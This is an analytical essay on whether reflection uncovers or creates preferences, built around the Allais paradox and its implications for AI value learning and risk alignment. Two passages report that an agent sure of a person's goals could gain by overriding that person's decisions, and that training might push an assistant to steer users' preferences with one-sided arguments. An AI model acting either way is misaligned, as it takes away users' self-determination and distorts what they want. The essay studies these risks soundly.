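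## Does reflection uncover preferences or create them?

Suppose a woman chose 1A and 2B, read Savage's argument, thought about the fees a dealer could charge her, and switched to 2A. She may have preferred 2A all along and needed help to see it, or the argument may have created a new preference. Her choices are the same either way. Which is true matters to anyone choosing on her behalf, because if one argument created the preference, another might have created a different one.

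### The search for a consistent preference

Much of welfare economics assumes that people already have the preferences that reflection reveals. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the method behind this idea, which they call preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. An economist who uses this method treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and measures their welfare by the result.

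Dietrich and colleagues find an early version of the idea in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article, which says that people normally correct such anomalies once they realise their preferences are inconsistent. Later experiments support this for some axioms, but not clearly for independence.

A medical example shows how purification works. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, whose earlier survey answers about hypothetical treatments violate expected utility theory. In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed fitting the answers to a model in which the patient may weight probabilities unevenly and give extra weight to losses. The doctor then resets those weights to the values that expected utility theory requires, keeps the patient's utilities, and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility.

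We can try a similar correction on Savage. In an earlier section, we fitted his first answers, 1A and 2B, and his preference for the outright gift with a utility of 0.85 for the smaller prize and uneven weights on the probabilities. If we keep the 0.85 but make the weights even, 1B is worth 0.8565 and beats 1A, and 2B still beats 2A. The ten chances in eleven are now worth 0.909, more than the gift. The correction therefore gives 1B and 2B, whereas Savage chose 1A and 2A after reflecting. It also reverses his preference for the gift, the answer he trusted most. Other figures could fit his answers and give a different result, but consistency alone is clearly not enough to show that we have found his preferences.

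### Where is the error?

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain errors. Households often fail to pick the cheapest of several tariffs for the same energy, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Price gives a ranking of the tariffs that doesn't depend on what the customer thinks of them. Dominated lotteries are similar, since anyone who wants money has a reason to take the better chances of getting it. But there is no comparable standard for ranking 1A against 1B.

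The medical correction treats the patient as having misjudged the probabilities. But someone who is told that an outcome has a 1% chance will, if asked, say that its chance is 1%. They may still give that 1% a lot of weight, which Buchak would call an attitude to risk. Expected utility theory often comes close to predicting people's choices, but Infante and colleagues deny that this tells us how people reason, so a departure from the theory need not be a mistake in reasoning.

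They object more broadly that purification treats each person as an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell. They illustrate this with Joe, who eats at a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake or fruit is displayed more prominently. If Joe had perfect attention, memory, intelligence and self-control, he would know exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts might not settle which is better for him. In that case, he would break no rule of reasoning by still taking whichever is more prominent. He could adopt a fixed ranking to be more consistent, but he would have made it up, and we would have no way to find it in the ordinary Joe.

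Some economists identify the inner agent with slow, conscious thinking, as opposed to fast intuition. Infante and colleagues reply that conscious thinking evolved later, as an addition to intuition, so they see no obvious reason to expect it to produce complete and consistent preferences on its own.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questioned three of Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's criticisms: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose rather than try to satisfy these preferences. Their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked.

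A defender of purification can avoid assuming an inner agent by defining purified preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes were consistent and otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. This definition works well for someone who values her health, goes on sugar binges and regrets every one of them, but badly for someone with the Allais pattern. She could switch from 1A to 1B, switch from 2B to 2A or, if she also accepts independence, give it up. Each is one change, and unless we have a reason to count one as smaller than the others, the definition doesn't select any of them. Dietrich and colleagues similarly argue that a circle of preferences doesn't reveal which one to correct. To know that, an economist has to find an error in how the person formed that particular preference.

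Infante and colleagues allow a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment has to assign each job seeker one home, although some have two and some have none, and can do so without claiming to have discovered where each person really lives. Similarly, the doctor could make the patient's answers consistent to reach a decision, without claiming to know what the patient really preferred.

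### When someone else could choose better

Bernheim and colleagues call a choice "improvable", rather than a "mistake", if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to find the best option would choose differently. A quick rule of thumb can be sensible for a busy person and still produce improvable choices.

Decisions can go wrong in three ways under this definition. People may misunderstand their options, misjudge their own aims, or fail to pick the option that serves those aims best. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove that someone has misjudged their aims. Suppose a man drinks a lot of sugary drinks and thinks the pleasure is worth the harm to his health. We could show that he had overlooked or misunderstood a consequence, but if he hasn't, no further fact can prove him wrong.

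Their definition doesn't require a person's aims to follow expected utility theory. So the woman's choice of 2B is improvable if her aims satisfy independence and favour 2A, but not if she cares about the worst case as Buchak's Rhoda does. The planner would know which is true, but real observers don't. The definition also assumes that she has definite aims.

People's doubts about a choice may not mean that they could have made a better one. In a follow-up experiment with 600 people, Bernheim and colleagues asked why participants lacked full confidence in the risky choices they were least sure of. Only 22% of these choices had a top-rated reason implying that the person might have decided better, for example by thinking harder about what they wanted. For 50%, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky. A person who feels uneasy after choosing 2B may still have no doubt that it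 was the right choice for her.

### Does a later choice deserve more weight?

A more cautious position gives a revised choice more weight because the person had more information when making it, without assuming that she had a hidden preference all along. She first saw two separate problems, and now she also knows how they are related and what people have said about them. Similarly, a doctor would follow a patient's latest instructions if the patient had learned more about the treatment since giving the earlier ones.

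This is a sensible default, but it only compares a person's later choice with their earlier one. In Osnabrück, some people broke the sure-thing principle after reading Allais's argument and others began to obey it after reading Savage's, although both groups knew more than before.

Further information can also undo the effect of earlier information. Among the California students who had no coin option, ambiguity aversion was much more common in the group that heard both Raiffa's argument and the reply to it than in the group that heard only the argument. Hearing one side may therefore move people away from the choice they would make after hearing both.

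The people in Osnabrück who switched to the Allais pattern may have discovered a concern for certainty that they had always had, or acquired one from the argument. Each of them had earlier answered 28 other problems, some of which might reveal such a concern. If those who switched had already shown more of it than those who didn't, the argument probably brought out a concern they already had. If they hadn't, it seems more likely that the argument persuaded them to adopt it.

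### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers define a person's good by what the person would want with full information. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts and to logic. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and made no errors in reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would upset his stomach further. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

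Lonnie lacks a fact, but the woman facing the Allais problem is told every prize and probability. She could still learn how the money would affect her life, and that might be enough to end the conflict. If she learned that 500 million francs would hardly improve her life more than 100 million would, she would choose 1A and 2A whether she followed expected utility theory or weighted probabilities as Rhoda does.

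If the conflict remains when she knows all this, we still have to decide whether the Allais pattern is itself an error. Railton's informed adviser makes no errors in choosing means to ends, but Savage and Allais disagree about what counts as such an error. Brandt's appeal to logic doesn't settle the dispute either, because the pattern violates an axiom but not the laws of logic. A full-information account can therefore determine how much she should value the prizes, but it needs a separate theory of rationality to determine how she should weigh the risks.

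These accounts also assume that there is a single answer to what a person would want. For idealised preferences to be well defined in this sense, three things have to be true:

1. Different routes of reflection lead to the same preference.
2. The preference lasts.
3. It doesn't depend on who presents the arguments.

Brandt's definition includes a version of the last condition. It requires the information to have its effect without the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, or rewards and punishments.

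### One answer or several?

The California students fail the test that different routes of reflection should lead to the same choice, if hearing only one side counts as a route. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, roughly three students in ten would choose differently depending on whether they heard the reply to Raiffa. Someone who thinks reflection uncovers preferences can fairly object that nobody has finished reflecting until they have heard both sides. A stricter test would give everyone the same arguments and vary only the order, which neither Slovic and Tversky nor Humphrey and Kruse did with the Allais problem.

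Esponda and Vespa's results are harder to dismiss because they didn't depend on one-sided arguments. In Ellsberg's problem, violations fell when people had to choose specifically for the events in which their choice affected the payoff, but did not clearly fall when people only learned which events those were.

For dominance, different routes of reflection probably do lead people to the same choice. No participant in Bonn chose a dominated option when the display made it obvious which option had the better chances. The clearer display plausibly uncovered a preference people already had.

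The best evidence on whether the result lasts comes from the Cornell students. Most of the other experiments ended on the day they began. By the start of their second session, the Cornell students had lost a little over a third of the consistency they gained in the first. Consistent answers can also change between sessions. Among students who faced the same sums both times, 77.7% of final answers agreed across sessions. If every choice had two options, slips in about 13% of the answers each time would produce that figure even if every student had fixed preferences. The results are therefore compatible with lasting preferences but don't show that everyone had them.

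There is less evidence on whether it matters who presents the arguments. None of the Allais experiments described above had different people present the same argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study suggests indirectly that the presenter may matter, since participants deferred to the opposite of independence as readily as to the axiom. The laboratory subjects distinguished more between axioms and their opposites, so the content of a rule matters, but people are probably also influenced by the fact that an experimenter has shown it to them.

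A person may thus have well-defined idealised preferences on some questions and not on others. In 2009, Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a similar compromise for ordinary choices, in which an economist keeps the preferences that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change and treats the rest as ambiguous. If we apply this to reflection, we can say almost everyone prefers better chances of winning money. For the Allais problem, we may have to report that a person would choose 2A after one kind of reflection and 2B after another.

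### Changing the principle instead of the choice

Reflective equilibrium is a different account of what reflection is for. Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955 for rules of inference, and John Rawls named it and applied it to justice in 1971. A person starts with general principles and judgements about particular cases, and where they conflict, adjusts one or the other until they fit together. Principles and judgements support each other when they fit, so neither is always the one to be revised.

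For this reason the method permits dropping an axiom. The woman can restore consistency by changing either choice or by giving up independence. If she accepted independence partly because it seemed right in every case she had considered, Allais's problem is a new case that counts against it. Savage also allowed for dropping an axiom, but purification as the doctor practises it does not, because the doctor decides in advance to keep the axiom.

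If she gives up the axiom, she still needs a principle that explains why the 89 shared tickets matter here, and it has to fit her other judgements. If she adopts Buchak's theory, she should check what it implies for insurance, investments and plans she makes in stages. Philosophers call a reflective equilibrium "wide" when the person has also considered rival theories and the arguments for them, such as the money pump. No experiment has come close to this, because the subjects considered only a few rules and choices, usually for an hour or two.

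Mongin argues that a decision rule gains normative warrant when subjects who have shown themselves to be rational endorse it on reflection. Reflective equilibrium helps explain how it could, since these subjects have brought their rules and choices into agreement. But one subject may settle on Savage's position and another on Allais's, and then both rules have a warrant. The same person might also reach either position, depending on which judgement she questioned first. Because reflective equilibrium doesn't guarantee a single end point, it supports the claim that her final preference is reasonable better than the claim that she held it from the start.

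She could also modify independence instead of dropping it, for example by accepting it except where one option guarantees a fortune. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects couldn't rewrite a rule, so someone who had reached an equilibrium this way might look in the data like someone who had left the conflict unresolved.

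## Should an AI that learns preferences correct these violations?

Some AI systems infer what people want from their choices, a process researchers call value learning. Suppose such a system manages money for a woman who chose 1A and 2B. The usual way to estimate what she wants from those two choices is to assume that her preferences obey expected utility theory and that she sometimes makes mistakes when choosing.

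### How a learner reads the Allais pattern

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) describes the most common model of this kind. The probability that a person picks an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, they almost always choose the better option. Researchers use such models to infer goals from behaviour and to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers.

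With only two options, A and B, the probability of choosing A is σ(β(U_A − U_B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). As in the first section, let v be the utility of 100 million francs on a scale where nothing is 0 and 500 million is 1. In both of Allais's choices, option A beats option B by 0.11v − 0.10. Writing x = β(0.11v − 0.10), the woman chooses 1A with probability σ(x) and 2B with probability σ(−x), so the likelihood of her two answers is

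σ(x)σ(−x).

This product is largest at x = 0, where it equals 1/4. For x to be 0, either β is 0 and she chooses at random, or v is 10/11 and she is indifferent between the options in both pairs. If her other choices show that she is reliable, the learner infers that she is indifferent, even though both of her choices were firm.

Greater reliability only makes the learner more certain of this. Suppose β is 1,000, so that someone with v = 0.95 would take 1A about 99% of the time. A learner that started with no information about v would now estimate it at 0.91, with a standard deviation of less than 0.02.

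The mistake carries over to other decisions. Savage refused to give up an outright gift for a 10-in-11 chance of the larger prize. If v is 10/11, the gift and the gamble are worth the same, so a learner with this estimate would trade his gift for the gamble if offered one extra franc.

Repeating the choices doesn't help. If the woman faces each choice 20 times and always answers 1A and 2B, the probability of her answers under the model is at most (1/4)²⁰, or about one in a trillion. But v = 10/11 is still the best explanation for a learner that considers only this family of models.

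Data from many people could reveal the problem. The Allais pattern and its reverse both have a likelihood of σ(x)σ(−x), so the model predicts that they will be equally common if people are equally reliable in both choices. But in Osnabrück, 50 people ended with the Allais pattern and 11 with the reverse.

### When the departures are systematic

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied what happens when a learner mistakes a systematic bias for noise. Nobody knows a real person's true goals well enough to score the learner's guesses, so they used simulated people with eight kinds of flaw, such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism. Treating a biased person as noisy could make the learner's guess about their goals worse than its guess before observing any behaviour.

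The same thing can happen with Allais's problem. Buchak's Rhoda, who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, has a utility of 0.6 for the smaller prize and chooses 1A and 2B. A learner using the noise model would estimate that utility at 0.91. It would be closer if it ignored her choices and guessed 0.5, the middle of the range.

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person's preferences can be easier to learn than a rational person's if the learner knows the bias. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whichever of four sets of goals she had, so her behaviour revealed almost nothing about them. A short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching her gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify her goals.

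Rhoda's answers are informative in a similar way. If a person is known to follow expected utility theory without error, the learner can infer from her answers only whether v is above or below 0.91. If she is known to square probabilities as Rhoda does, the learner can infer whether v is below 0.33, between 0.33 and 0.83, or above 0.83.

In many of the simulations, knowing the type of bias was enough for the learner to beat the noise model, even without the bias's exact strength. But the learner was given the type, and with a real person it would have to infer it.

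### Why behaviour can't separate aims from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe a person by a set of goals and a "planner", the process that turns goals into actions. For any goals at all, some planner produces exactly the behaviour that the learner observed. At least four descriptions fit the woman's answers:

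| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Highest expected utility, with v = 0.95 | Took 2B by mistake |
| Highest expected utility, with v = 0.85 | Took 1A by mistake |
| What Rhoda wants, with v = 0.6 | Without mistakes |
| The opposite of what Rhoda wants | Always picks the option she wants less |

Watching her longer might show that she always takes 2B. That would rule out an occasional slip, but she could still be making the same mistake each time.

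A natural response is to prefer the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find that it doesn't help. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the last row is about as simple as the third. An even emptier description, in which she wants nothing and just does what she does, is close to the simplest possible. (They prove this for any reasonable programming language. Their further claim, that sensible descriptions are more complicated than the empty ones, rests on looser arguments.)

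The learner therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or a plausible error, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Observation can't supply them. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and nobody would take the last row of the table seriously. But people don't agree on an assumption that would decide between the first row and the third, which is the dispute between Savage and Allais. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky's experiments as evidence that people's judgements of what is rational differ and can change after an argument.

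Knowing how a person reached a decision may help. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to lose to flatter Bob and have judged from his confidence that he is ahead. She makes the same call either way, but knowing her reasoning could help show which she wants. Similarly, if the woman says she took 1A for its guarantee, that supports the third row, although people don't always know their own reasons.

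### Predicting her or acting for her

How much these violations matter depends on what the system is for. In the Bonn experiment, about half of the subjects chose a dominated lottery when the display made it hard to see that the other lottery offered better chances. A system that forecasts sales should predict that choice, but a system that buys on the subjects' behalf should get them the better lottery.

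An AI can easily predict that a person who chose 1A and 2B in the Allais problem will choose them again. When acting for her, it could copy her attitude to risk, correct it to fit expected utility theory, ask her to reconsider, or keep several models of her and act cautiously.

### Copying her attitude to risk

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives an example of why an AI agent needs to know someone's attitude to risk. Nate and Kate both like a new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate tries for the new restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. An AI that knew only how much they liked each restaurant would wrongly try for the new one on Kate's behalf.

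"Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems" distinguishes "proxy agents", which represent a user, from "off-the-shelf tools", whose developers set the attitude to risk. Copying the user's attitude to risk makes most sense for a proxy. If an assistant writes emails and makes commitments in the woman's name, other people will take its decisions as hers. Copying her attitude also avoids imposing a disputed theory on her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational people need not follow expected utility theory, and Buchak's theory offers one way to defend her two choices.

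Copying a person's preferences may matter even when it doesn't change the result. Suppose a cautious client learns that her adviser gambled her retirement savings and won. She has lost nothing if she cares only about money, but if she also minds having her savings put at risk, the adviser has deprived her of something she values, even though she is richer.

One objection is that an agent that copies a user's choices also copies her mistakes. In Bonn, it would have bought the dominated lottery for some users and the better one for others, depending on which display they saw. Clatterbuck and colleagues allow for guardrails against unreasonable attitudes. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't cut across lanes of traffic just because its owner does.

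An agent that copies people's attitudes to risk must also find out what those attitudes are. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that any existing formula describes people well enough, since the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They consider real behaviour a more valid guide than hypothetical choices, and they consider people's general descriptions of their attitude to risk more reliable than their choices between lotteries. By that standard, a person's two answers to Allais's problem are a poor guide for an agent, because they are hypothetical choices between lotteries.

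An agent with the right goals may still not take the right risks. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* that agents make different trade-offs when they have to stop once their resources run out. A developer therefore has to check how the agent behaves as well as which utilities it uses.

### Correcting her choices

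The case for correction is strongest when almost everyone would accept it, as with dominated lotteries. For the Allais pattern, the main argument for correction is that an agent with these preferences could pay to make a plan and pay again to abandon it. But a developer can program an agent to keep to its plans more easily than anyone can get a person to do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a related defence, in which an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation by refusing any option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

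Correction also requires deciding which answer to change, and the noise model can't help with that because it treats her as indifferent. The philosopher Johanna Thoma raises a similar problem in the abstract of a Global Priorities Institute seminar talk, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. She observes that people's attitudes to small and large stakes tend to be inconsistent, and that expected utility theory rules out the combination without identifying which attitude to adjust.

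An AI that corrects people's preferences could go much further than changing one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent that is sure of someone's goals and regards the person as imperfectly rational can score better by overriding the person's decisions. They conclude that the robot most helpful to an irrational person would take over that person's decisions. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not account for self-determination, which most people would object to losing.

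Correction looks more reasonable when one system acts for many people. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom such a system represents. The system's designers can consider each user's decision separately or the combined effect of all the decisions. In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), a shorter piece on the same argument, Thoma says the choice between these approaches can make a difference whenever there is risk, even if one user's result doesn't affect another's.

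Allais's problem shows how. Suppose an agent makes the same choice for 10,000 users, each with a separate draw. On average, the results are:

| Choice for everyone | Users with nothing | Users with 100 million | Users with 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1B | 100 | 8,900 | 1,000 |
| 2A | 8,900 | 1,100 | 0 |
| 2B | 9,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

In both pairs, moving from A to B leaves 100 more users with nothing and gives 1,000 users 500 million instead of 100 million. A designer who simply adds up the benefits to users will therefore make the same choice in both pairs, as expected utility theory requires.

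But each user faces only one draw, and a good average doesn't help someone who wanted a guarantee and ended up with nothing. A designer who cares about equality might also treat the two pairs differently, because the 100 unlucky users would be the only ones with nothing under 1B but would join 8,900 others under 2B.

### Asking her to think again

If the agent asks the woman to reconsider, it doesn't have to decide by itself which choice was the mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models of human choice that give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought, and an agent could likewise give more weight to a reconsidered answer.

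But much depends on how the AI asks, since some people in the experiments moved towards whichever argument or rule they were shown. An AI assistant could influence its users in the same way over many conversations.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises this worry more generally. People form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems, so a high rate of satisfied preferences doesn't show whether a system respected what its users wanted or shaped it. For example, if developers rewarded an assistant whenever users ended up with consistent preferences, training could favour explanations that push people into consistency. Such an assistant might present Savage's case well and Allais's badly, even if nobody intended it.

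Developers could reduce the risk by having the assistant give both arguments in random order, describe the lotteries in more than one way, let the user keep both choices, and ask again a few weeks later. This would be reasonable for a decision about a pension but excessive for one worth 25 cents.

The assistant's own preferences matter too. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng study the risk preferences of language models and how alignment training shapes them. However, a model's caution doesn't show whether it satisfies the axioms, since it could satisfy independence just by always choosing the safer option.

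To test whether a model's choices obey the independence axiom, researchers would have to present linked choices in separate conversations, with new prizes and wording, because its training data probably includes Allais's original problem. Testing whether the model endorses the axiom would require a design like Nielsen and Rehbeck's, including the control axioms. If the model accepted every rule it was shown, its support for independence would mean little.

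### Coherent extrapolated volition

Instead of asking her, a sufficiently capable AI might predict what she would decide after ideal reflection. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something like this for humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. In his proposal, the AI should act only where those wishes agree.

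In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures for harder cases. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now.

Savage's switch to 2A was a short-distance change, since he needed only a table to accept it. But the woman may read the same table and keep 2B. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should accept Fred's choice once he says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree." He doesn't apply this rule to an AI powerful enough to grant a wish that would kill Fred. The choice between 2A and 2B doesn't put anyone's life at risk, so the rule for human helpers seems the better guide.

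The proposal doesn't require the AI to turn people into expected utility maximisers. In a mailing-list message a few weeks later, titled *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that humans don't make decisions by expected utility, and that the AI should ask what extrapolated people would decide, a broader question than what they would want. Those extrapolated people would then also decide whether to keep the independence axiom.

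LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: the great difficulty of building such a system and the possibility that people's values don't converge. Values can also fail to converge within one person, if her final choice depends on which arguments she hears or how she thinks about them. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* raises the further problem of what kind of model captures the part of a person we hope to amplify. A model trained on the woman's past choices might predict her choice of 2B perfectly and still be useless for predicting how she would respond to Savage's table.

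Yudkowsky had doubts too, and declared part of the essay obsolete before he had finished it. He wanted the system to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and to listen carefully for "no". If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. This is sensible advice for a system that can safely wait. An agent that manages a pension often can't, because leaving the money where it is also exposes the client to some risk.

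### Keeping several models

An agent that has to act can admit that it doesn't know which description of the woman is right. It keeps the first three rows of the earlier table and works out what each implies:

| Description of her | 1A or 1B? | 2A or 2B? | The gift or ten chances in eleven? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took 2B by mistake, v = 0.95 | 1A | 2A | Gift |
| Took 1A by mistake, v = 0.85 | 1B | 2B | Gamble |
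| Like Rhoda, v = 0.6 | 1A | 2B | Gamble |

All three descriptions favour better chances of the same prize, so the agent can correct a dominated choice without settling the dispute over independence. Where they disagree, it can ask her whether she would take the gift or the gamble. The first description becomes less likely if she would take the gamble and more likely if she would take the gift, as Savage did. But taking the gift would also support a version of Buchak's theory with a different risk function, which fits all of Savage's answers without treating any of them as a mistake. Her answer would narrow the possibilities, but it can't show whether choosing 2B was an error.

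If the agent can't ask, it needs a rule for combining the descriptions. It could average their recommendations, weighted by how likely each description is, but that applies expected utility theory to the uncertainty about which description is right. It could instead give more weight to the description under which its choice would turn out worst, but that builds in a concern for the worst case, so neither rule is neutral between Savage and Allais.

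Clatterbuck and colleagues report Buchak's argument that when we decide for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should adopt the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. This protects people from gambles they would have refused, but it can also cost them money. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce an investment firm's figures for model portfolios, in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. A cautious agent would have left a client who could tolerate the larger loss with less than half as much money.
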